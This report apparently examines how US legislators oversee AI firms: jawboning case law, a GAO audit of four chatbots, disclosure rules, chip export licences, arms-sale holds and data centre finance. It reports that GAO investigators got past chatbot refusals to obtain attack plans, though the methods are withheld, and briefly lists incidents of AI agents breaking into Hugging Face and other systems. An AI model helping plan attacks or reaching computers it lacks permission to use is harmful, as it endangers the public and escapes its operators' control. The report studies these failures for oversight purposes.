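Under the First Amendment, legislators and other officials may criticise speech and try to persuade a company to stop carrying it, but they may not threaten the company into doing so. In *Kennedy v. Warren* (2023), the federal appeals court for the western states considered whether a senator's letter was persuasion or a threat. The court's decisions bind federal trial courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

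In September 2021 Warren wrote to Amazon's chief executive about a book on COVID-19 that she accused of spreading misinformation. She complained that Amazon's search results promoted the book, called this "potentially unlawful", and asked the company to review its algorithms and report publicly within 14 days. The book's authors, its publisher and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who wrote the foreword, sued her. They asked the court to order her to retract the letter and not to send similar ones.

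The court refused. It considered four factors:

- the letter's wording and tone
- whether Warren had power over Amazon's conduct
- whether Amazon had understood the letter as a threat
- whether the letter mentioned any consequences if Amazon refused

Warren had used strong language, but the judges read the letter as an attempt to persuade. As one of a hundred senators, she could not punish Amazon alone. She had not said she would do anything if Amazon refused, and the judges found no evidence that Amazon had changed its algorithms because of her.

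The Supreme Court applied similar factors a year later in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) and let a claim go ahead against Maria Vullo, who had headed New York's financial regulator. According to the complaint, she told insurers that she would overlook some of their violations if they stopped doing business with the gun rights group. Unlike Warren, Vullo could investigate and fine the companies involved.

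A specific threat from committees that could carry it out swayed NASA in 1984, but under these rulings, a chair who uses such a threat to get a company to suppress speech helps the company's case in court. A senator who lacks that power and makes no threats is legally safe but easy to ignore.

It is less clear how far the rulings protect a company's decision to release a model. The company would have to show that it was being pressured over protected speech, and courts have not settled whether a model's weights or answers count. A chair who asks a company to delay a model because it can break into computers is also in a stronger position than one who dislikes the political opinions in its answers. A chair is safest sending a letter that asks for information and leaves the decision to the company.

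### Senator Hassan's audit of four chatbots

Maggie Hassan, a Democratic senator from New Hampshire, got information about AI models without having to ask the companies. As ranking member of the Joint Economic Committee, she asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, to investigate how people could misuse commercial AI. Under its rules, the GAO gives requests from ranking members the same priority as requests from chairs.

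The audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026. According to MeriTalk (2026), investigators used survey and web traffic data to choose four widely used American platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about a mass-casualty attack and two to one about economic harm from an attack on the electrical grid. They ran the tests covertly in the spring.

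All four platforms initially resisted, for example by refusing requests or suspending accounts. The investigators got around these safeguards and obtained usable information from every platform in less than 12 hours. They then drew up plans, checked them by doing research, visiting sites and consulting experts, and judged them largely viable. The published report does not link any platform to its detailed results, and it withholds the prompts and the methods used to bypass the safeguards.

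The GAO admitted that many of the details were already on the internet. It was more concerned about speed, because the platforms had helped finish work in hours that might otherwise have taken weeks or months. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) adds that the platforms made some mistakes, such as putting roads in the wrong places.

Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester could extract harmful material by lying about the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify the findings. It also objected that the GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance, and the GAO agreed. Google noted that the investigators had tested earlier models. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused many requests, and asked which details had come from the chatbot and which from elsewhere. The GAO referred the company to the report's description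 of methods and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately given information that could help an attacker. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release.

The four tests show that safeguards on popular products could fail, which was enough for Hassan's purpose, but they establish little about how often. If investigators could get past the safeguards on only 47 per cent of comparable platforms, they would still succeed on all four about one time in twenty, since 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. The results therefore fit a wide range of failure rates, and they don't show which company has the best safeguards.

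OpenAI's question about where the details came from matters more, because the investigators drew on outside sources and their own experience as well as on the chatbots. To measure what the chatbots added, the GAO would need to compare these plans with plans made by equally skilled investigators who worked without AI.

Hassan's method avoids several obstacles that other minority members face. The investigators could use the products like any other customer, so they did not need the companies' consent. The GAO works for Congress, so the White House could not stop it from publishing, whereas administration officials did stop the Commerce Department's testing centre from publishing in June. But the GAO cannot use this method on a model that a company has not yet released. The audit took most of a year, and by the time the GAO published it on 18 November, several companies had moved on to newer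 models.

The audit may have more effect in January, when Hassan takes over the Senate Homeland Security Committee. She has promised that one of its first hearings will cover AI risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure, and she wants Congress to pass legislation quickly.

### What a legislator may publish

A legislator who learns something important about a model may want to make it public. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause says that members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for what they say in either chamber. The clause protects them from prosecution and lawsuits over their legislative work, so a senator who reveals a secret in a floor speech cannot go to prison for it.

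The Supreme Court explained the limits of this protection in *Gravel v. United States* (1972). On the night of 29 June 1971, Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska called a meeting of a subcommittee on public buildings, which he chaired. He read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and put the rest into the subcommittee's record. He later arranged for Beacon Press, a private publisher, to publish the papers. When a grand jury investigating the leak called one of his aides to testify, Gravel tried to block the testimony.

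The Court ruled that the Clause covered the meeting and protected both the senator and the aide for their legislative work. The Clause did not cover the arrangement with Beacon Press, because private publication was not an essential part of the Senate's work. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) the Court held that it does not protect press releases and newsletters either. A senator with secret test results would therefore be much safer reading them in a committee hearing than handing them to a reporter.

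Each chamber can still punish its own members. The Senate set its rules for intelligence in Senate Resolution 400 of 1976, which created the Intelligence Committee. To publish classified information that the executive wants to keep secret, the committee must vote to do so and then notify the president, who has five days to object personally in writing. If the president objects, the committee can refer the matter to the full Senate for a decision. A senator who discloses the information outside this process risks an ethics investigation, and the Senate can censure the senator, remove them from the committee or expel them.

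The House has a similar rule. Its Intelligence Committee used it in January 2018, when the Republican majority voted to release a memo about FBI surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. Trump also wanted the memo public and did not object, and it came out four days after the vote. The case therefore did not test what happens when a president tries to stop a release.

In May 2011, Senator Ron Wyden told the Senate that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government was secretly interpreting its surveillance powers, but the rules barred him from saying what the interpretation was. His warning had little effect until Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents two years later. Because the government's cyber tests of AI models are classified, a senator worried by the results would likewise have to choose between giving a vague warning and risking punishment.

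Congress set a different rule for export licences in 50 U.S.C. 4820(h). The Commerce Department keeps licence applications confidential because they contain commercial secrets such as customers and quantities. Committees may see the applications but may not publish confidential information from them unless the full committee determines that withholding it "is contrary to the national interest". The president does not get five days to object, and the whole chamber does not have to vote. A ranking member can obtain the records on his or her own but cannot release them without the committee.

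### Brian Mast's release of chip licence records

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used this power on 19 November 2026 to release information on applications by Nvidia and AMD to sell AI chips to China. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) presents the release as an exercise of the chairman's own authority, but the statute requires a determination by the committee. *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, quotes a determination in the committee's name that closely follows the statute.

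The companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved 879,868, or about a quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). The committee said that every application had described as "low" the risk that the chips would be diverted to someone other than the approved buyer. Mast also said that Nvidia's applications named two companies he believed were fronts for smuggling.

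Much of the criticism concerned buyers on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) calculates that four listed companies received nearly a third of the approved chips. The dates in RedState's article make this figure less damaging.

| Buyer | Chips approved by 11 May | Joined the Pentagon's list |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 | January 2025 |
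| Alibaba | 75,000 | June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | June 2026 |

The four companies account for 272,000 chips, about 31 per cent of the total. But when officials approved the sales, only Tencent was on the Pentagon's list of military companies, and its share was about 17 per cent. That is still a lot of advanced chips for a company officials had been warned about. Critics who want to show that officials ignored the Pentagon's judgment should use the 17 per cent figure.

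The records also cover approvals rather than deliveries, and they list none of the approved chips as shipped by May. Publishing them then could still have affected almost all of those chips. Nvidia later told investors that it had shipped a fraction of what it was allowed to. By the time Mast published the records, more than six months after May, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping, so publication could prevent far fewer shipments.

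Legislators can ask a company about its commitments and publish the questions, even when they have no legal power to block a release. In July 2024, five US senators wrote to OpenAI asking whether it would honor its pledge to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research, and whether it would give government agencies its next foundation model to test before deployment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said publicly that the company was committed to allocating at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company, and that it was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next foundation model. A letter like this can put a company's position on the public record, but it doesn't compel the company to answer or prove that it has kept its commitments.

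The committee had already scheduled closed interviews with Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, for 1 and 2 December when Mast published his release, so the release did not prompt them. The Commerce Department had stopped Chinese companies from renting Nvidia computing power in other countries three days earlier, and Nvidia had also decided to stop shipping before the release. The release gave lawmakers exact numbers to ask about, and Democrats have used the approvals to criticise Lutnick. There is little sign so far that it reversed an export decision.

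House members interviewed Huang for nearly 11 hours. Mast complained that the phrases they heard most often were "I don't recall" and "I don't know", but Meeks said Huang conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, which he had previously denied. In Republic World's *Huang Admitted Chip Diversion to China Under Oath*, Meeks adds that Huang routinely deletes text messages, probably including some with Trump, and that he promised to preserve future ones.

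The next day, Teter was asked whether Huang had wanted him to approach the government about Megaspeed as a favour to Alice Huang. He said that one "must consider the possibility", according to *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican staff. Both accounts come from politicians or their staff, who chose what to report from long closed interviews. The full transcripts would let outsiders check whether the accounts left out anything important.

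Huang also met privately with Jim Himes, the Democrat who will take over the House Intelligence Committee in January. A Republican spokesperson for the committee called the meeting inappropriate, and the current chair, Rick Crawford, asked Huang to give the whole committee a classified briefing. Huang had good reason to meet Himes, who could not yet issue a subpoena but would soon be able to.

### Incidents that companies knew about first

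Lawmakers have to know there is something to ask about before they can request records or publish them. They learned of several AI incidents in 2026 only after a company or its victim announced them, sometimes months after the events began.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July, with precursors from early May | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
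| Claude models breach three organisations during tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents probe US government websites | Over the summer | By 25 September | By 25 September |

The dates for the Hugging Face attack come mainly from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) covers the second case, and the Associated Press reported the third. The word "by" gives only the latest possible date, so Anthropic may have known about its breaches for days or weeks before announcing them.

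OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it. Most of the delay came earlier, before anyone at the company recognised the agents' message board as dangerous. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and raised the alarm before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. Fire-alarm oversight worked here only because the victim could detect the attack and was willing to announce it.

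Some lawmakers have complained that Anthropic concealed incidents in which its models affected government websites, according to an Axios report relayed by the Russian newspaper Kommersant. According to another Axios report, cited in *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) on the progressive news site Common Dreams, Anthropic and OpenAI were investigating "tens of thousands of incidents" between them. Many of these may be trivial, but legislators cannot tell how many are serious without a common definition of an incident or access to the companies' records.

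A senator could partly solve this by asking a broader question than one about a single breach already in the news. The senator could ask every developer to list each case since January in which a model reached a computer it had no permission to use, with the dates the event happened and the company discovered it. A company could refuse, but it would be refusing a specific and reasonable request, and a chair could repeat the question with a subpoena. The answer would still include only what the company had noticed. If a senator had asked OpenAI on 19 July whether its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the company could have truthfully said it did not know of any such attack.

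## Committee holds on exports, from arms to AI chips

Before the State Department approves a major arms sale, it tells two congressional committees in confidence and usually waits if one of their leaders objects. No law requires it to wait, but the custom mostly held for almost half a century, until the Trump administration began to override it openly in 2025. It is still the clearest working example of an informal veto in American government. No such custom ever covered AI chip exports, so members of both parties have tried to create a review by statute.

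### How an arms sale passes through the committees

The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) traces the custom to a letter of 18 February 1976. In it Lieutenant General H. M. Fish, who ran the Pentagon's arms sales agency, promised Senator Hubert Humphrey of the Foreign Relations Committee that Congress would get preliminary, classified notice of coming sales. In 2012 the State Department gave the practice its present form, which it calls tiered review because the time allowed depends on the weapon and the buyer. A sale now goes through these steps:

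1. The department informally notifies the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Foreign Relations committees, 20 to 40 days before it plans to give formal notice.
2. The chair and ranking member of each committee, four people in all, ask questions. They may want to know how the buyer will use the weapons or what it did with earlier ones.
3. Any of the four can place a hold, and the department then generally doesn't send the formal notice.
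4. Officials negotiate with the objector. They can supply more information, drop an item, add conditions or seek a promise from the buyer. This step has no deadline.
5. Once the hold is lifted, the department sends formal notice, which starts a statutory clock of 30 days. For NATO members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand the clock runs for 15 days.
6. If Congress has not enacted a joint resolution of disapproval when the clock runs out, officials can sign the deal or issue the export licence.

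A sale that nobody objects to therefore spends between 35 and 70 days in the two review periods. Days when Congress is in recess still count. For most buyers, the law requires formal notice of sales of major defence equipment worth at least $14 million and of other defence articles or services worth at least $50 million.

Tina Kaidanow, then a senior State Department official, told a House subcommittee in 2017 that the confidential stage lets members raise concerns without damaging relations with the buyer. A foreign government doesn't have to respond to a public insult if it never hears of the objection. The four leaders are better placed than the Gang of Eight because they have committee staff whose job is to follow arms sales, and they hear of a sale before anyone has signed a contract.

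### Why the hold matters more than the vote

Congress has never blocked an arms sale with a joint resolution of disapproval. Such a resolution needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. The Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank in Washington, therefore considers the informal hold one of the few practical ways Congress can intervene in a sale.

Congress came closest to blocking an arms sale in 1986, when its opposition led President Reagan to reduce a sale to Saudi Arabia. On 8 April he proposed to sell 1,700 Sidewinder missiles, 100 Harpoon missiles, and 200 launchers and 600 reloads for the Stinger, a missile that one person can carry. The Senate voted against the sale by 73 to 22 and the House by 356 to 62. Reagan vetoed the resolution on 21 May, but wrote to Bob Dole, the Senate majority leader, the same day that he would leave out the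 Stingers. The Senate then voted 66 to 34 to override the veto, one vote short of two-thirds, and the sale went ahead without the Stingers.

From 1974 the law gave Congress a stronger check than it has now, letting the two chambers stop a sale with a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. In October 1981 the House adopted one against the sale of AWACS radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia, and the Senate rejected it only after Reagan made written commitments about the sale. The *Chadha* ruling of 1983 ended such vetoes, and Congress later substituted the joint resolution. When General Fish made his promise, Congress could still block a sale without the president's signature, so the Pentagon had good reason to settle objections early, and the custom continued after Congress lost that power.

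Getting a vote on a resolution is easier in the Senate than in the House. In the Senate, a supporter can move to discharge the resolution from the Foreign Relations Committee after 10 days, and debate is limited to 10 hours. The arms export law provides no similar way for House members to get a resolution out of the Foreign Affairs Committee, so the committee's majority can block it by not acting on it.

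### What holds have achieved

Bob Corker, a Tennessee Republican who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, used this kind of leverage under presidents of both parties. In early 2016 the Obama administration wanted to sell Pakistan eight F-16 fighters and cover part of the price with American military aid. An attempt in Congress to bring a resolution against the sale to a vote failed that March, but Corker had refused to let the aid go towards the aircraft. Because of his objection, the State Department told Pakistan in May to use its own money. The sale lapsed when Pakistan did not accept the offer by the deadline.

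Corker's best-known hold was much broader. On 5 June 2017 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut off relations with Qatar. All five countries except Egypt belong to the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of six Arab monarchies. Three weeks after the break, Corker wrote to Secretary of State Rex Tillerson that he would clear no more sales of lethal equipment to the council's members until he could see a way to resolve the dispute.

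The hold covered only sales still in informal review, not deals the committees had already cleared. The administration respected it, even though President Trump had visited Riyadh in May to celebrate new arms deals. Corker lifted it in February 2018, after more than seven months, but the Gulf states did not end their dispute until 2021. He could delay American sales indefinitely, but that gave him little influence over the dispute.

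These cases are public because the objectors wanted them to be. The Congressional Research Service concludes that strong opposition during consultations has changed the timing and content of some sales and may have dissuaded presidents from proposing others.

### How officials got around the holds

An administration can send the formal notice despite a hold, as the State Department's inspector general confirmed in 2020. The notice starts the usual 15- or 30-day review period. The president can also skip that period by declaring an emergency. The law requires a detailed justification for the emergency but does not let Congress reject it.

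| Date | Sales | Objection | How officials proceeded | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | 22 transfers to Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Jordan, about $8.1 billion | Members of both parties, over the war in Yemen | Emergency waiver | The threat from Iran |
| February 2025 | Bombs and missiles for Israel, more than $7 billion | Hold by Gregory Meeks, over the war in Gaza | Formal notice despite the hold | Israel's defence needs |
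| May 2025 | Helicopters and F-16 parts for the UAE, about $1.4 billion | Hold by Meeks, over the war in Sudan | Formal notice despite the hold | The security of a regional partner |
| January 2026 | About $6.7 billion for Israel and $9 billion for Saudi Arabia | Meeks complained that officials had cut short the consultation | Formal notice without settling his questions | Israel's self-defence; stability in the Gulf |

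In 2019 the Senate passed resolutions against all 22 transfers, and the House passed three of them. Trump vetoed those three, and the Senate failed to override him. In 2025 Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected alone. The UAE was accused of arming the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese militia that the US government has accused of genocide. The Stimson Center argued that overriding Meeks's hold signalled tolerance of that support.

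Administrations of both parties have also declared emergencies more often. Antony Blinken, President Biden's secretary of state, declared them for Ukraine in 2022 and 2024 and twice for Israel in December 2023. His successor, Marco Rubio, declared one for Israel at the end of February 2025. In March 2026, he used the power in seven notices covering Israel, the UAE, Jordan and Kuwait.

The custom lasted as long as it did partly because it burdened the executive so little. A hold usually delayed officials by a few weeks and let them settle an objection before it became a public dispute with an ally. The State Department also needed the same committees' support for its ambassadors' confirmations and its own legislation. Both parties had reason to keep the custom, since ranking members could place holds too and every majority expects to be in the minority eventually.

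The administration could override the 2025 holds with few consequences. They came from Gregory Meeks, a member of the minority who controlled neither his committee's agenda nor its subpoenas. The committee's chair, Brian Mast, belonged to the president's party and was leading an effort to reform arms sales, while a presidential order of April 2025 aimed to speed them up. Punishing the administration by statute would have required two-thirds of both chambers to overcome a veto. After overriding Meeks in February without penalty, officials had less reason to hesitate in May.

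Meeks is in line to chair the committee in January. He could then back a hold with subpoenas, or refuse to move bills that the State Department wants. Corker's success is only a partial guide to how that would go, because he and the president at the time belonged to the same party.

### A review for AI chips

The Commerce Department has no tradition of waiting for a committee leader's consent before licensing AI chip exports. When Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, no custom gave legislators a chance to object first.

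Ten days after the announcement, Mast introduced a bill that Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) described as a call for oversight in the style of arms sales. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), would require the Commerce Department to send each proposed licence for China, Russia and four other countries to House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking at least 30 days before approving it. The committees would see the number of chips, the buyer and the conditions. Officials would have to certify that the buyer does not support its country's military or intelligence services, and that the sale would not leave American customers short of chips or erode the American lead in computing power.

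The bill would also cancel existing licences and stop new ones until two weeks after the administration sent Congress a strategy on chip exports. Unlike the arms export law, it included no emergency waiver.

The bill covers data centre chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more. This measure is roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The bill also covers some slower chips with fast memory, including the H20, a weaker model that Nvidia designed for China.

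Congress could block a licence by enacting a joint resolution within the 30 days, under the Senate's fast-track rules for arms sales. The committee can take 10 of those days, and the president has another 10, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto, or 11 to 12 calendar days. If the committee and the president use all their time, eight or nine days remain for votes in the two chambers and any attempt to override a veto. Congress could pass an ordinary law afterwards, but the chips might have shipped by then.

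The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). Bills to restrain a president rarely get that much support from his own party. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reports opposition from outside the committee. The activist Laura Loomer complained that the bill would give Congress a veto that belonged to Trump, and warned that Democrats could use it to approve sales to China. The bill would not allow this, because it lets Congress block a licence but not grant one. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post criticising the bill for limiting Trump's authority. Mast replied that Sacks was free to advise Trump to sell H200s, but that his own advice was the opposite.

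Later versions moved away from the arms sale model and towards a direct ban on the best chips.

| Version | Notice to committees | Special vote to block a licence | Most powerful chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, December 2025 | 30 days | Joint resolution, with fast-track rules | No separate ban |
| Senate bill, April 2026 | 30 days, or 60 in summer | None | A separate "restricted" class |
| Mast's amendment, June 2026 | 30 days, or 60 in summer | Joint resolution, without fast-track rules | Banned with no end date |
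| Defence package, as reported in December 2026 | Text not yet released | Text not yet released | Banned for at least 18 months |

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), by the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, puts chips that score 21,000 or more in the restricted class. An H200 falls below that line, while a B200 from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation scores about 36,000. The class also includes chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 that score as little as 4,800, so a company could not avoid the restrictions by designing a new chip to score 20,900. The wait is longer in summer, so an administration cannot let it expire while Congress is away, as it can with arms.

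But the Senate bill dropped the joint resolution. Committee leaders would get advance notice of a licence and could complain, but the department could still issue it on day 31. Mast's version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), kept the resolution but left out the rules that force a vote on it, so a Senate minority could have filibustered a resolution or the majority leader could have declined to schedule it.

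### The industry's objections

Two companion bills cover smuggling and chipmaking. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to track their location or monitor inventories. The MATCH Act would press allied countries to stop selling China certain chipmaking equipment, and would extend American controls to those countries' companies if negotiations failed.

Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, argues against all three. In 1998 he voted for a defence bill that put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers then built satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of American controls. He expects chip customers to avoid American parts too, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more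 than 300,000 a year earlier.

The satellite case is a warning, though it fits some of these bills better than others. The 1998 rules applied to buyers everywhere, including allies. The AI OVERWATCH Act restricts sales to a short list of adversaries, and Mast's version would exempt trusted American companies from some licence rules when they operate chips in friendly countries. The MATCH Act is closer to the satellite case because it puts pressure on Dutch and Japanese suppliers, who may resent it. Huawei's growth doesn't clearly support either side, because it came just after Washington loosened its rules on the H200 but before many of the approved chips had reached China.

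The Semiconductor Industry Association called the proposed tracking mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". An August 2025 text by the Republican Bill Huizenga had tried to address that concern by requiring only technology that was feasible when the law took effect (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). Nvidia has since weakened the objection. Maggie Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that the company would require some cloud customers outside the United States to adopt software that can locate its processors for government audits. The software may still do little against smugglers, since it relies on customers' cooperation.

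Lobbying won the equipment makers a concession. An earlier draft of the MATCH Act would have forbidden companies such as the Dutch firm ASML to service restricted machines already in China. They will need American permission instead. The change matters to ASML, which expects about 20 per cent of this year's revenue to come from China.

### Who can keep a measure out of the defence bill

All three bills went into the NDAA negotiations because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades, while a separate bill can easily fail in the Senate or be vetoed. Members vote on the final package as a whole, so the decisive step is the private negotiation over its contents, where a measure can be dropped without anyone voting against it.

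Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under arms embargoes. The Senate passed it in October as part of its defence bill. Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025) records that the compromise text of 7 December left it out. The White House and Nvidia had opposed it. Banks later told Nvidia's Jensen Huang that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat the bill.

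The defeat was partial. Senator Jim Banks claims in his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the administration took up the bill's core principles in its January 2026 rule on the H200. He has an interest in saying so, but Newsmax also described the rule as tying exports to sales to American customers.

Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version in July 2026. The House-passed bill had no comparable provisions, so supporters needed the negotiators to adopt the Senate's text. By convention, negotiators from the Armed Services committees ask the leaders of other committees before including measures in their areas. In the Senate, the Banking Committee handles export controls, so its chair, Tim Scott, had a say over all three bills.

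According to Eastland's anonymous sources, House and Senate leaders had already agreed when Scott gave the final approval on Thursday 3 December, shortly before he opened a televised hearing with Huang. A year earlier, he had used the same position to get his own priorities into the defence bill, including limits on American investment in Chinese technology, as he described in Fox Business' *Scott pushes 'aggressive posture against China'*.

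Scott's position was much stronger than that of a senator who writes to an AI company, because the bills would probably have stayed out if he had done nothing. A model release goes ahead if the company does nothing about a senator's objection. An arms hold worked because inaction also blocked the sale, for as long as officials treated silence from the four leaders as a reason to wait.

Several things had changed since the GAIN AI Act failed. The Korea Times reported that the White House, which had not endorsed the new bills, had added provisions to the AI OVERWATCH Act on Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centres. The ban on Blackwell-class chips also matched what Trump had said he wanted. Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China and told investors to expect no revenue there, so it had less business to protect. Huang had also lost influence after a scandal over his relationship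 with a woman whom US intelligence reportedly suspects of spying for China, an allegation that Beijing rejects. And Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, had promised to work for the chip provisions. Outsiders cannot tell which of these mattered most to Scott or to the party leaders.

As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text of the defence bill, and Congress had not passed it. Eastland's sources expected the text within days, with few changes to the three measures. A veto would be risky for Trump, since Congress overrode his December 2020 veto of an earlier defence bill.

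The text will determine whether Congress gets a special vote on chip licences. If it follows the Senate bill, the notices will go to House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking, both of which will have Democratic chairs from January. The chairs would then have 30 days to persuade the Commerce Department not to approve a sale. The department would have no legal duty to comply, just as the State Department had none to respect Meeks's holds.

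## Data centres, public money and commitments that are hard to reverse

A chipmaker needs a licence to ship advanced chips to China, so legislators have a decision they can object to. Most spending on data centres involves no such decision. A developer that buys private land, borrows from private lenders and builds in the United States needs nothing from Congress or the president. Legislators can intervene mainly where a project needs public help, such as federal land, a loan guarantee or a tax exemption, and intervening is much harder after construction starts.

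### Why timing matters so much

Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build and will be worth $12 billion when finished. Before the developer spends anything, giving up would cost it the expected profit of $2 billion. Once it has spent $5 billion that it cannot recover, it can spend another $5 billion to get a data centre worth $12 billion, so giving up would cost it $7 billion. B in the earlier model has therefore risen from $2 billion to $7 billion. An expected penalty of $3 billion would have stopped the project at the start but would not stop it now.

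These numbers are invented, and a real developer could resell some of its land and chips. But they show why a legislator who first hears of a project at the groundbreaking ceremony is usually too late to stop it. The legislator may still have time to ask for changes, such as a smaller second phase, because these put less of B at risk.

Companies can make very large commitments without giving legislators a chance to delay them. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, in *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026), put OpenAI's commitments at nearly $1.4 trillion over eight years, or about $175 billion a year, through deals with Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, CoreWeave and others.

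On 22 January 2026 Warren and three other Democratic senators asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to have the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the main financial regulators, investigate the debt used to finance AI. Finance News Network's *Senators Call for AI Debt Probe* cites an estimate from the rating agency Moody's that investment related to data centres will reach at least $3 trillion over five years, much of it borrowed. An investigation might make lenders more cautious about new loans, but it would not cancel existing debt.

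| What the project needs | Who in a legislature can delay it | When withdrawal becomes expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Private land and private loans only | Nobody; members can ask questions or call for an inquiry | When the company signs for power, buildings and chips |
| Federal land | Leaders of the committees that oversee and fund the department that owns it | When building starts under a signed lease |
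| A federal loan or guarantee | Appropriators, if officials need new money; otherwise only through pressure | When lenders pay out money because of the guarantee |
| A new federal tax credit | Chairs of the tax-writing committees, by leaving it out of a bill | When companies invest on the strength of it |
| A grid connection | Mainly state legislators, through the laws that govern utilities | When the utility builds lines and power plants |
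| State grants or tax relief | State finance chairs and, in Virginia, a special commission | When the state signs an agreement with the company |
| An agreement with a foreign government | Leaders of the committees that deal with chip exports | When the host country starts to build, although officials can still withhold chips |

Members of Congress have little direct control over grid connections, which utilities and their regulators handle. Warren and the Republican Josh Hawley have asked the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, to make data centres report their energy use every year, according to a summary on the news aggregator Feedbagel. State legislators can do more, and Florida now requires data centres to pay their own utility costs rather than shift them to other customers, according to Florida Phoenix's *Florida has a new law regulating AI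 data centers* (2026).

### OpenAI and the federal backstop

With a federal loan guarantee, the government promises to repay lenders if the borrower cannot, so lenders accept a lower interest rate. If a guarantee cut the rate on a $10 billion loan by two percentage points, the borrower would save $200 million a year, and taxpayers would take on the risk of default.

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told the *Wall Street Journal* that a government guarantee could lower the cost of financing AI infrastructure. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for investment in chips, she replied "Exactly", according to Common Dreams. She withdrew the suggestion within hours. The next day David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, ruled out any federal bailout for the industry. A few hours later, according to Tom's Hardware, Sam Altman wrote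 that OpenAI did not "have or want government guarantees" for its data centres.

Warren wrote to Sacks and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 18 November. In the letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she asked what aid they planned to give AI companies and whether they had prepared an explicit or implicit backstop. She also asked for the dates and attendees of any meetings with companies about a backstop. She set a deadline of 1 December, but her office says the White House never answered. On 29 January she asked Altman similar questions. It is unclear whether he replied.

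OpenAI dropped the idea of a guarantee twelve days before Warren's first letter, so the letter cannot explain the reversal. Public criticism and Sacks's statement are better explanations. The letters were more useful for drawing attention to requests that OpenAI had not clearly withdrawn. On 27 October, nine days before Friar's interview, the company asked the White House to work with Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, among other things. It also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees.

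Warren wrote that OpenAI wanted these guarantees to support its own risky investments in data centres. But in the passage quoted by The Blaze, a conservative news site, OpenAI asked for loans and guarantees for manufacturers that supply the industry, and mentioned data centres only in connection with the tax credit. OpenAI would benefit if its suppliers could borrow cheaply, but taxpayers would be guaranteeing the debts of, for example, a transformer factory that could also sell to other customers, rather than OpenAI's own debts.

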